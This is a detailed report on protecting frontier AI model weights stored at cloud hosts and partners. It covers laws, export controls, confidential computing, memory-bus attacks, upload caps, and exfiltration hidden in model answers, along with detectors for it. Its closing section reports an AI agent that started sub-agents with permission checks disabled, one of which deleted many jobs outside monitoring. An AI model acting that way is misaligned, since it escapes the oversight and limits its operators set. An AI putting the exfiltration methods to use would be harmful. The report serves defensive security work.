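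The average defence contractor is a small manufacturer or engineering firm. It has more in common with a neocloud or a company that supplies training data than with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which employ large security teams and already undergo independent audits. Whatever the host, an owner should follow the inspector general's recommendation to the Pentagon and check security before awarding the contract and at least once a year afterwards. For weights, the first check matters more, because failing a later audit doesn't undo a theft.

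### Whether penalties deter

Recent penalties for stealing trade secrets range from trivial to severe.

| Case | Individuals | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google's AI infrastructure | One day less than a year in prison; nearly $190,000 in restitution | US sanctions on five connected Chinese entities |
| Tokyo Electron, TSMC's chip process | Ten years for Tokyo Electron's former employee; two to six years for three people at TSMC | NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) |
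| Sinovel, AMSC's turbine software | Two managers charged, but living in China when the court sentenced the company | $1.5 million fine; $57.5 million settlement; $850,000 to other victims |

If a thief has a 10% chance of getting caught, Ding's sentence amounts to about five expected weeks in prison, and the Tokyo Electron employee's to a year. Criminologists generally find that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, so good logs at a host may deter theft more than harsher laws would. Ding's sentence is a poor guide to what a thief of weights would face, because the judge thought his thefts feeble. A person who sold a frontier model to a foreign government would probably get a much longer sentence.

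Companies can treat a penalty as a cost. Sinovel's fine and settlements came to just under $60 million, less than 11% of the $550 million or more that the judge found AMSC had lost. A 2016 amendment has since raised the maximum fine to three times what the stolen secret was worth to the convicted organisation, including the research costs it avoided. For a model that cost $200 million to train, the fine could reach $600 million. Prosecutors would still have to prove the company's guilt and collect the money from assets that US courts can reach. A large cloud host has plenty of assets in the United States, so the threat of a fine is much more credible against Microsoft than it was against Sinovel.

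The Tokyo Electron fine was tiny for a company with annual revenue of about $16 billion, and the court suspended it for three years, the Taipei Times reported. The reason for the fine is a more useful model than its size. Prosecutors held the company responsible for supervising its employee and found that it had not made every effort to prevent the breach. This liability gives managers a reason to watch their staff even if they would never order a theft. It probably does less to prevent theft by a technician who steals from a host's customer for private gain, because the host does not benefit.

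A state can't be imprisoned, and other countries' courts seldom let anyone sue it. Its intelligence officers can avoid a foreign indictment by staying at home. Sanctions and public accusations do some harm, but an intelligence service that expects to stay hidden will give them less weight. Legal penalties are better at deterring the people it recruits, who usually live where the police can arrest them. A state can weaken that deterrent by offering recruits enough money or a safe place to go.

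### Duties on developers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how. Developers that sign it agree to keep a register of the devices and locations where weights are stored, and to vet employees and contractors who could access them. They should also report serious security breaches, including exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that the model was involved. These duties fall on the developer, even when another company's machines host the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have signed as developers of their own models, which does not commit them to follow the code for other companies' models that they host.

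California took a narrower approach in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model trained with less compute falls outside the law, however capable it is. Those of these developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure "unreleased model weights" against transfer by insiders or outsiders.

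The law doesn't define "unreleased". AI companies usually call weights released when anyone can download them. If the law uses the word that way, the duty covers the weights of a model sold only as a service, including copies held by hosts. But the same law requires developers to publish a model's "release date", which for Claude or GPT would be the day customers could first use it. If "unreleased" means not yet available to customers, the duty doesn't cover most of the weights that cloud partners hold.

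California's reporting rule is weaker still. A theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so a developer that discovered a theft would have no duty to report it under that provision until it killed or injured someone. The developer would then have 15 days to report it, and the penalty for a violation can reach $1 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

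New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the New York law also defines a frontier developer as the person who trained the model. Developers have only 72 hours to report most incidents, but unauthorised access to weights counts as an incident only if it causes harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

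Illinois will require the kind of outside check that the Pentagon postponed. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to examine their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a developer's framework covers its hosts, an auditor could ask how the developer supervises them, but the law does not require the hosts themselves to be audited.

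A host may have a separate duty to its shareholders. US securities rules require listed companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Losing Claude's weights might well be material to Amazon, but a small private neocloud would have no such duty. Neither rule would make the host tell Anthropic first, so the contract has to require that.

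### Export controls

Export law can bind whoever sends a controlled item abroad, so it can apply directly to a partner company. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exemptions for companies based in allied countries. A cloud company that wanted to copy such a model to an overseas data centre would have had to comply. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to apply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

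The government returned to export controls on 12 June 2026, this time for two particular models. Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

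Nobody had stolen anything, but the government was concerned that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software flaws. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises media reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Claude's hosts, had found the weakness and reported it to the White House.

Two weeks later Commerce cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. It wrote in a letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for export, transfer within a country or "deemed export". A deemed export means giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Giving a foreign administrator at an American hosting company access to model weights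 could count as one.

Commerce said it had evaluated the models' "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Diversion means that an export reaches someone the government did not approve, which is also the danger with a partner's copy of the weights. But the June order cut off query access, which does not by itself erase the weights from a host's disks.

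| Rule | Does it reach the partner? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Only through the developer's own duties | In force for developers that sign |
| California SB 53 | No, unless the partner trained the model | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No, unless the partner trained the model | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, though an auditor might examine how the developer supervises hosts | Takes effect in January 2027; audits from 2028 |
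| AI Diffusion Rule | Yes, if the partner exported the weights | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| June 2026 export controls | Commerce addressed them to Anthropic; its hosts felt them when it turned the models off | Lifted on 30 June 2026 |

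## Running weights on machines the partner cannot read

A host can promise by contract not to read the weights. Confidential computing makes the owner less reliant on that promise by running the model inside a hardware-protected area that the host's own administrators are not meant to be able to read. It protects well against an administrator who has only software access, but much less well against someone who can open the machine, and the host's managers can always arrange for someone to do that.

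### Why ordinary encryption is not enough

Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, because disks and network cables can handle encrypted data like any other data. But to produce each token, a machine multiplies the weights by numbers derived from the user's text, which requires the weights in unencrypted form.

Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on numbers that stay encrypted. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes it as too immature for the size and speed of AI models. Habryka cited this paper when he argued that Claude's hosts could probably read its weights.

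Weights in use are also easy to find. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a serving machine copies them into the memory of its accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculation, where they stay in large continuous blocks for as long as the service runs. In ordinary deployments, the weights are unencrypted when they cross the connection between the main processor and the accelerator. *CloakLM* cites an earlier attack, Hermes, that rebuilt a neural network exactly from recorded traffic on that connection alone.

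### From an encrypted file to a running model

The protected area is usually called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, weights reach it in five steps:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and stores the file with the host. The host can copy the file but cannot use it.
2. The host starts a protected area on the main processor and loads an approved program into it. The hardware blocks everything else on the machine from reading that area, including the hypervisor, the software that divides one computer into several virtual machines. The accelerator starts in a protected mode of its own.
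3. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs a statement containing it. This is called attestation. The statement also includes a new public key, which anyone can use to lock a message that only this protected area can open.
4. The owner's key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program. If both are right, it locks the key to the weights with the new public key and sends it.
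5. The program unlocks the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model.

On some accelerators, the weights can stay encrypted until they are inside the accelerator. On others, the main processor decrypts them in its protected area and encrypts them again for the accelerator, so both chips must be secure.

A matching fingerprint shows only that the machine is running the approved program, which could still leak the weights. If the host built the program, it could have hidden a function that copies out the weights, and if the owner built it, the function could copy out the customers' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the host and the owner share the source code, build the program separately and check that the results are identical.

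The owner also has to keep its list of approved programs up to date. Suppose engineers find a flaw in version 1 and replace it with version 2. If the key server still accepts version 1, a thief can load the old program, receive the key and use the flaw to take the weights.

### Who keeps the key

The most convenient place to store the key is the host's key-management service, which may already be able to check attestation statements. It is also the worst place if the owner distrusts the host, because the host could bypass the service's rules. The owner's account is a weak point too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of a thief who takes over an owner's administrator account at Amazon, finds the encrypted weights, and changes one policy to gain permission to decrypt them.

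An owner can avoid this by running the key server on its own machines, but it then has to secure that server and write the code that checks the statements. A mistake in that code could release the key to an unprotected machine.

The third option is to create the key inside the protected area and never let it out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively including this. Keeping the key inside is awkward in practice because some protected areas have no permanent storage and would lose the key when they restart.

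For especially dangerous models, the paper also suggests keeping the key server offline until a machine needs to load the weights. This suits a model with a few approved users better than a commercial service that starts new machines at all hours.

### Who drops off the list, and who stays

The owner no longer has to trust most of the partner's administrators. They can still stop the protected machine or copy its encrypted files, but they cannot read its memory. The owner must still trust the people who write or approve the program and those who can change the rule for releasing the key.

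Chip makers also matter more, because every step depends on their hardware and signing keys. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only method for extracting a root secret from EPYC Milan, an older AMD server processor. The processor derives its keys for signing attestation statements from that secret.

The numbers below are invented, but they show how the headcount could change at one host.

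| Group | Could take the weights alone from an ordinary server | Could take them alone from a protected server |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators who control the host's software | 600 | 0 |
| People who write, build or approve the program that handles the weights | 20 | 20 |
| People who can change the rule for releasing the key | 10 | 10 |
| Engineers at chip makers who could plant a flaw | 30 | 30 |
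| **Total** | **660** | **60** |

If each person has a one in 100,000 chance of stealing the weights in a year, the risk from individuals falls from 0.66% to 0.06%.

The host might also have 200 technicians who can open the machines but do not control the software. The table leaves them out because, on either kind of server, each would need an accomplice to steal the weights. A technician and an administrator are very unlikely to both decide to steal independently, but a manager can order them to work together, and an intelligence service can recruit both.

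The zero for administrators also depends on the protection having no flaws. If 50 of the 600 control the machines' start-up software and learn of a flaw that the host has not fixed, the total rises from 60 to 110.

Confidential computing should therefore greatly reduce theft by lone employees. It should also reduce theft by outside hackers, because a hacker who takes over an administrator's account gets no more access than the administrator has. It protects least against a host whose managers want to steal the weights.

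### Hiding users' data is a different job from hiding weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat keeping users' data secret and keeping weights secret as separate goals, and a system can meet either one without the other. Many products sold as confidential AI are meant to protect users' data. Cohere's *Security Model*, for example, describes an AI developer's service that hides customers' prompts and answers from the company operating the machines.

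The largest such project is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. It originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, alongside its agreement to use Google's Gemini technology, Apple extended the system to Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a combination of Nvidia accelerators, Intel processors with a protection called TDX, and Google's Titan security chip.

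Apple added several safeguards to what the chips provide:

- Apple keeps a ledger of every Google machine in the system, and nobody can alter past entries without detection. This makes it harder to slip in a tampered machine.
- For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on signing keys from at least two independent companies, so stealing one company's key is not enough.
- A separate protected machine, isolated from outside inputs, holds the keys.
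- Apple controls the software and publishes it for outside researchers to inspect. Its devices send data only to software it has approved.

Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. If Google's Titan chip supplies one of the two signing keys, the second key protects better against outsiders than against Google.

Apple makes these promises about users' data and none about whether Google can read the weights of Apple's model. The same barriers would probably help protect weights if Apple sent them encrypted and released the key only after attestation. But weights are harder to protect in one respect, because a thief who breaks into a single machine that runs the whole model can get all of them. If 10,000 identical machines share users' requests equally, the same break-in exposes only about one request in 10,000, and Apple designs its system so that an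 attacker can't steer a chosen person's requests to a particular machine.

### Cheap hardware on the memory connection

In the autumn of 2025, two research teams published three attacks that defeated the protections on server processors. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket.

The attacks exploit a trade-off in how these processors encrypt memory. With the same key, the same data stored at the same address always encrypts to the same result. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major root cause of two of the attacks. An observer can recognise repeated data, and old encrypted data still decrypts correctly if someone puts it back. Fixing this requires new processors, because the encryption is part of the chip.

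The Battering RAM attack, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirected protected memory addresses. The board it used cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only recorded memory traffic. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. Neither relied on a software bug, according to Keysight (2025).

In TEE.fail, disclosed that October, the WireTap team extended its approach to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes an account that the attack takes three minutes. An engineer at the blockchain company Ritual puts it at about 15 minutes in the essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the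 state of permissionless TEEs*, and a repair visit could give an attacker enough time by either estimate.

None of these boards accessed an accelerator's own memory, where most of the weights are during use. The danger to weights is that a thief with a stolen attestation key can make an unprotected machine look protected, and the owner's key server may then send that machine the key to the weights. TEE.fail showed that an attacker can use stolen keys to get around Nvidia's protection in this way, running AI programs unprotected while the checks still pass.

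In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a board from $159 of parts that makes some writes to DDR5 memory fail without the processor detecting it, so the processor keeps using old data. After one brief visit to the server, they could carry out the attack through software. On Intel's TDX, they could read another customer's protected machine, but only in the default mode. They could also make their own machine pass attestation as a trusted one, in both the default mode and the stronger optional mode.

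In November, researchers published two attacks on AMD processors that needed no board on the memory connection. XCA's *Mior* (2026) corrupts the protection during server start-up. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the start-up software, and the machine must contain a device such as a graphics card, as AI servers usually do. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported that the researchers could read and change a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They tested only one processor but think two earlier generations may be affected. In the other attack, Skyfall, a team from ETH Zurich and Google recovered an encryption key from a test machine.

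| Attack | Access needed | Cost of equipment | Processor protections affected | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Under €50 | Intel and AMD, with DDR4 | Intel called it out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access and control of the server's software | Under $1,000 | Intel, with DDR4 | Intel called it out of scope |
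| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the server's software | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD, with DDR5 | Both called it out of scope; AMD planned no fix |
| DDRop (2026) | One brief visit and control of the server's software | $159 in parts | Intel and AMD, with DDR5 | Researchers told both makers before publishing |
| Mior (2026) | Control of the hypervisor and start-up software, plus a device such as a graphics card | No interposer | AMD | Fix dated August; server makers due to receive it in December |
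| Skyfall (2026) | Control of the hypervisor | No interposer | AMD | Fix dated August; server makers due to receive it in November |

Chip makers' responses depend on the kind of attack. AMD fixes flaws that software alone can exploit, although the dates suggest that some servers will stay exposed for months. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that attacks requiring an interposer are outside what the company's protections cover, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position. An owner that relies on affected processors may therefore have to accept the weakness until the host replaces them.

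### When the host is the suspect

The makers' position is reasonable if the thief is an outsider. A hacker in another country cannot plug a board into a server, and large cloud companies have guards, cameras and biometric locks. *TEE Anchor* also points out that tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better than other sites. A processor whose security guarantees exclude physical attacks is still very useful to a customer who worries mainly about remote hackers or other customers on the same machine.

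The host itself could carry out these attacks more easily than an outsider, because it already has both the physical access and the control over software that they require. It employs the guards, keeps the visitor logs and decides who may open a server. Schneier objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that protected areas are supposed to address. An owner that distrusts its host does need protection against physical attacks, even though Intel and AMD never promised it.

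The exclusion is also a problem at the highest security levels, SL4 and SL5. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND requires protected areas at these levels to include protection against physical attacks. Intel and AMD processors with these weaknesses do not provide that on their own, so an owner aiming for SL4 would need locked cabinets, tamper sensors or guards who answer to someone besides the host.

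Ordinary attestation does not establish where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The research found that an attacker could divert a connection that relies on attestation from a genuine server to a compromised machine without the user's knowledge. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation statement to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

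Intel has proposed a partial remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data-centre operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. The owner of the weights could then reject a machine in a stranger's laboratory, even if the machine's other statements looked valid. The Ritual engineer's essay calls the proposal the most important near-term development. But the operator provides the signature, so it would not expose an operator that tampered with its own machines.

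Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, doubts that customers should try to avoid having to trust the host. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes her arguing that no layer of security is unbreakable and that confidential computing's real use is to make forced disclosure of customers' data too expensive. She adds that a cloud company would be foolish to steal from customers, because one whistleblower could destroy the business.

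Her argument resembles Max Hodak's, and confidential computing makes it stronger. One administrator might otherwise secretly read the weights from a keyboard. Confidential computing means a theft requires someone to order it, someone to open the machine and someone to control its software, and any of them could talk. The weights could still be stolen by a small group whose members trust one another, or through a flaw like Mior that removes the need to open the machine.

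### Which chips support it, and what it costs

Nvidia's H100 accelerators have built-in confidential computing, and its newer Blackwell chips also encrypt the links between accelerators. Link encryption matters for large models, whose weights are spread over several chips.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much confidential computing slowed one server with eight accelerators by running the same work with the protection on and off.

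| Work | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Answering requests, with the software set up well | About 1% to 3% |
| Answering requests, with unsuitable software or settings | 30% to 40% |
| Training on eight accelerators | 10% to 13% |

Most of the avoidable slowdown comes from communication between the chips. In confidential mode, each command from the main processor to an accelerator takes at least 12 microseconds longer. In a simplified test with about 181 commands for each step of the model, sending them separately made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the researchers recorded the commands in advance and sent them as one bundle, each step took only 4% longer.

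At a 3% loss, a service that needs 10,000 accelerators would need about 300 more, a modest price for protecting a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. But Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, and they assumed the security was sound instead of testing it. They also did not measure models spread over several servers, where they expect confidential computing to be harder.

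It is less clear whether partners can be kept from reading weights on accelerators that the cloud companies design themselves. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as on Nvidia's. Amazon said in 2024 that it planned to offer an end-to-end encrypted path to Trainium2. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, runs Gemini on TPUs inside a protected system, though Google's promises about it concern users' data rather than model weights.

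If an accelerator has no protection of its own, the owner can attach it to the main processor's protected area and have the hardware block other programs from accessing the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight", because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

Even if its protection works perfectly, a chip designed by the host has another weakness, because the host vouches for its own hardware. An independent company signs part of the attestation when Nvidia's accelerators run in Amazon's building, but with Trainium, Amazon makes the chip, operates the machine and vouches for both. The same is true of Amazon's Nitro. The Ritual engineer praises Nitro as the simplest system to verify but considers it no help against an Amazon insider with physical access. NCC Group's favourable review of Nitro is useful because it came from outside Amazon, but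 a design review cannot show what someone later did to a particular machine.

### Whether anyone protects frontier weights this way

As of early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is publicly known to run its frontier models at a large cloud company with the weights fully hidden from the host, though they may do so in some places under private contracts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell confidential computing, but that doesn't mean they use it for Claude or GPT.

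The closest known case is Gemini, which Google has offered since 2025 for customers to run in their own data centres, on Nvidia accelerators with confidential computing. Because the customer hosts Google's weights, the protection has to keep them from the people who control the building. Some of these customers run Gemini on networks with no outside connection, where Google could not monitor remotely for tampering.

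## Limiting outflow, requiring two people and tracing copies

An owner that cannot hide its weights from a host can still protect them by capping how fast data leaves the machines that hold them, requiring a second person to approve access, and marking each partner's copy so that a leaked copy can be traced to that partner. The host would have to operate the caps and approvals, but the owner can add the marks itself.

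### A cap on outgoing data

Sending one terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second and 93 days at one megabit per second. A company that caps outgoing data at the lower speed has three months to notice a theft over the network, even if the thief controls every machine behind the cap.

Extra copies weaken this protection. If ten sites hold the same model and each is capped at one megabit per second, a thief who controls all ten can take a different tenth of the file from each and have all of it in about nine days. The owner could restore the original 93 days by giving each site a tenth of the allowance, but each site could then serve only a tenth as many customers. If the sites belong to several hosts, no single host can enforce the total.

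Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Redwood Research, 2024) describes a strict version of outflow limits. In this design, every cable enters the data centre through its only entrance, and the outgoing cables physically cannot carry data quickly. Several independent devices count the data that leaves. Staff work in groups of five who watch one another, and guards search them on the way out. Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, gave a 25% chance that upload limits would cheaply stop any thief who doesn't get past the building's physical security, and a 60% chance that they would be a useful defence without such a strong guarantee.

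### Why a service needs outflow

A cap on outgoing data can't be lower than the traffic a service needs to answer its customers. At two bytes per token, a one-megabit-per-second line carries 62,500 tokens a second. That is enough for about 600 customers receiving 100 tokens a second each, far fewer than the leading developers serve.

The forum post *text compression can help secure model weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. On those figures, a cap on outflow alone would delay a thief by about a day. A commenter used published token counts to estimate one to ten terabytes of text per data centre per day and one to ten terabytes per model, which is a similar ratio.

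Another commenter objected that a thief who used the whole line for a day would make every customer's request fail, so somebody would notice. A thief who wants to stay hidden has to stay within the spare capacity. If the cap is 25% above normal traffic, the theft takes four days instead of one.

The owner can lower the cap by compressing the answers. In Greenblatt's scheme, the machines on both sides of the cap run a weaker model whose theft the owner could tolerate. Both copies predict each token of the answer, so the inner machine sends only the information needed to correct the predictions, and the outer machine rebuilds the text.

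Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of compression in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. They shrank ordinary chat answers to about 9% of their size without changing a word. For maths and coding problems, they asked the model to restate its answer briefly, then compressed the shorter version, which brought the size down to about 3%. If all traffic compressed that well, the one-day delay would become 11 days at 9% or 33 days at 3%.

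The researchers also had a small model ask a large one ten yes-or-no questions, so that the large model sent only ten bits across the boundary. This method is too unreliable for a commercial service. Among problems that the small model had failed and a larger model had solved, the small model then solved 23% to 72% of the easier ones but only 7% to 38% of the harder ones.

### Thieves can compress too

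A thief can compress a model much more than a company serving customers can, because only the thief can accept a file that takes a lot of work to restore. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model to about a sixteenth of its size and repaired it with a little extra training. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. Cloudflare's *Unweight*, a method for companies that need to run a model at full quality, makes it only 22% smaller.

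| Situation | Time to move one terabyte of weights |
|---|---|
| One site, one gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| One site, one megabit per second | 93 days |
| Ten sites, one megabit per second each | 9 days |
| One site, one megabit per second, weights compressed 16-fold | 6 days |
| Ten sites, one megabit per second each, weights compressed 16-fold | 14 hours |

The last two rows assume that the original file uses two bytes per weight. A file that already uses one byte per weight can't be compressed as much, so those times would roughly double.

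The result may also not carry over to frontier models. When Brown and colleagues shrank a larger model about tenfold, its score on the same test fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, although they gave it only a twentieth as much repair training. They suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might shrink 160-fold. They based that figure on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, because they did not fully test the compressed model.

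Attempts to make weights harder to steal in pieces have had little success so far. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. Greenblatt suggested rearranging the weights at intervals so that fragments stolen at different times would not fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could undo the rearrangement for a single layer, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.

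### Data hidden in answers

Even if the cap blocks everything except the model's answers, a thief who controls the server can hide the weights in those answers. A model usually has several reasonable choices for the next word, so the server can encode data in the words it picks. An accomplice with an ordinary customer account then collects the answers and decodes them.

Brown and colleagues estimated how long such a theft would take for a model the size of GPT-4, assuming that the thief controls 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data they receive. If the accounts receive only text, the theft takes about 6,000 days, or 190 days with 32-fold compression. If each account also receives one image a day, stealing the compressed model takes less than four days. They also assumed a 0.1% chance of detection each day, so compression raises the text-only theft's chance of success from 0.25%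 to 83%. The inputs are rough, but the estimates show that a host whose service produces images or video needs much tighter checks than one that sends only text.

An owner can look for hidden data by repeating some of the server's work:

1. The service logs each request, the answer, and the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices.
2. A separate trusted machine picks logged answers at random and runs the same requests with the same seeds.
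3. The machine compares the two answers token by token. An honest server's tokens nearly always match.

A model's outputs don't always match when they are recomputed, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. A careful thief can hide data among these differences. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) calculated that, for one model with 30 billion weights, a thief who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing information to carry stolen data. A one-terabyte theft that would otherwise take a day would take more than 200 days.

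That calculation treats the weights as impossible to compress. If a thief could shrink them 16-fold, 200 days would become about 13.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested a newer method, which adds up weak evidence over many answers, on four models. When the thief did not know the seed, the method caught every simulated attack, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. A thief who knows the seed can confine the changes to places where honest machines also disagree. On one model, the method caught none of these attacks within 250 answers, even when each token carried 0.03 bits of stolen data.

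At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens. A service sending a terabyte of text a day would need nearly a year and a half to produce them, and the thief would have to collect every answer. But Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that small secrets could still leak. A 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400 tokens, and a host that already stores the encrypted weights needs only the key to decrypt them.

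### Who controls the cap at a partner's site

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) is the most detailed account of these controls by a developer. Anthropic called its outflow limits "preliminary" and more experimental than its other measures. To set them, the company had to learn how data was leaving its systems. It hoped eventually to make the limits so low that even a thief who had already broken in would find it very difficult to steal weights before anyone noticed.

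By February 2026, Anthropic was claiming only that the limits made large thefts "more time-consuming and detectable", and it gave no speeds. Its next risk report, in August, again listed ten controls on weights, including outflow limits. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company redacted its caveats on six of the ten without revealing which six. The post also summarises Anthropic's warning that its attack surface grows as it adds computing capacity at providers with uneven security.

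In May 2025 Anthropic also listed controls that its partners must have, including multi-factor authentication, code review by several people, audit logs, protections against insiders, and approval of access to deployed models. The list doesn't mention outflow limits. It only gives examples, so partners may have such limits anyway, but the document doesn't require them.

A host that agreed to a cap on outflow would run it on its own network equipment. The host would need to exempt some large transfers, such as sending a new model from one data centre to another, and a thief could try to use the exemption. The cap would not stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, or stop the host's managers from copying the weights to another machine in the same room.

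If the host allows it, the owner can test a cap on outgoing data by trying to send a few hundred gigabytes of random numbers out of a server that normally runs its model. The owner would then record how much got through and how long the host took to call. A successful test would be better evidence that the cap works than a network diagram, though the host could change the settings afterward.

The trusted machine that checks answers needs its own copy of the weights. If it sits in the host's data centre, the host is checking itself. If the owner runs it, the owner sees customers' requests and answers, which some customers may have chosen the host to prevent. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the logs and that the thief cannot physically reach the hardware, but a dishonest host could alter the logs and get to the hardware.

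### Two-person approval

Two-person approval prevents anyone from getting access to the weights alone. According to the May 2025 report, Anthropic requires an employee to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's permission at the time of the request. The permission is temporary.

In the earlier example, 75 people each had a one in 100,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, which added up to an annual risk of 0.075%. If a theft needed two of them, and each decided independently to steal, each of the 2,775 possible pairs would have a one in ten billion chance. The annual risk would fall to about one in 3.6 million.

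Real approvals are much weaker than that, because an honest colleague who handles many requests a day may approve a false one out of habit or trust. If a dishonest employee has a one in ten chance of getting a false request approved, the annual risk is 0.0075%, which is still a tenfold improvement for very little money.

The two-person rule also helps against outside hackers, who often get in by taking over one employee's account. They would also have to deceive a second person or take over a second account, and the company's security staff could notice the extra request.

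A manager with authority over both people can undo much of the benefit of requiring two. If five managers could each order one employee to make a request and another to approve it, and each manager has the usual one in 100,000 chance of wanting to steal, they add a risk of up to 0.005%, about 180 times the risk from independent pairs. The employees might refuse or report the order, so the true risk should be lower. The company can reduce it further by choosing approvers who don't report to the requester's manager.

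Requiring approval in software also doesn't stop people who can reach the weights through hardware. Suppose 100 people at a host could copy the weights by logging in and another 20 could do it by opening the machines, and each has a 0.001% chance of stealing them. The total risk is about 0.12%. An approval rule that cuts the risk from the first 100 people by 90% leaves about 0.03%, and two-thirds of that comes from the 20 people the rule doesn't cover. To cover them, the host would have to send technicians in pairs and keep both on camera. Greenblatt's groups of five would be a stricter version of this.

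Programs acting for an approved person need the same limits as the person. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, and the company learned of them from the deletion. The company has since added controls that would very probably have blocked this. But a second person who approves a colleague's access may not know what the colleague's software will do with it.

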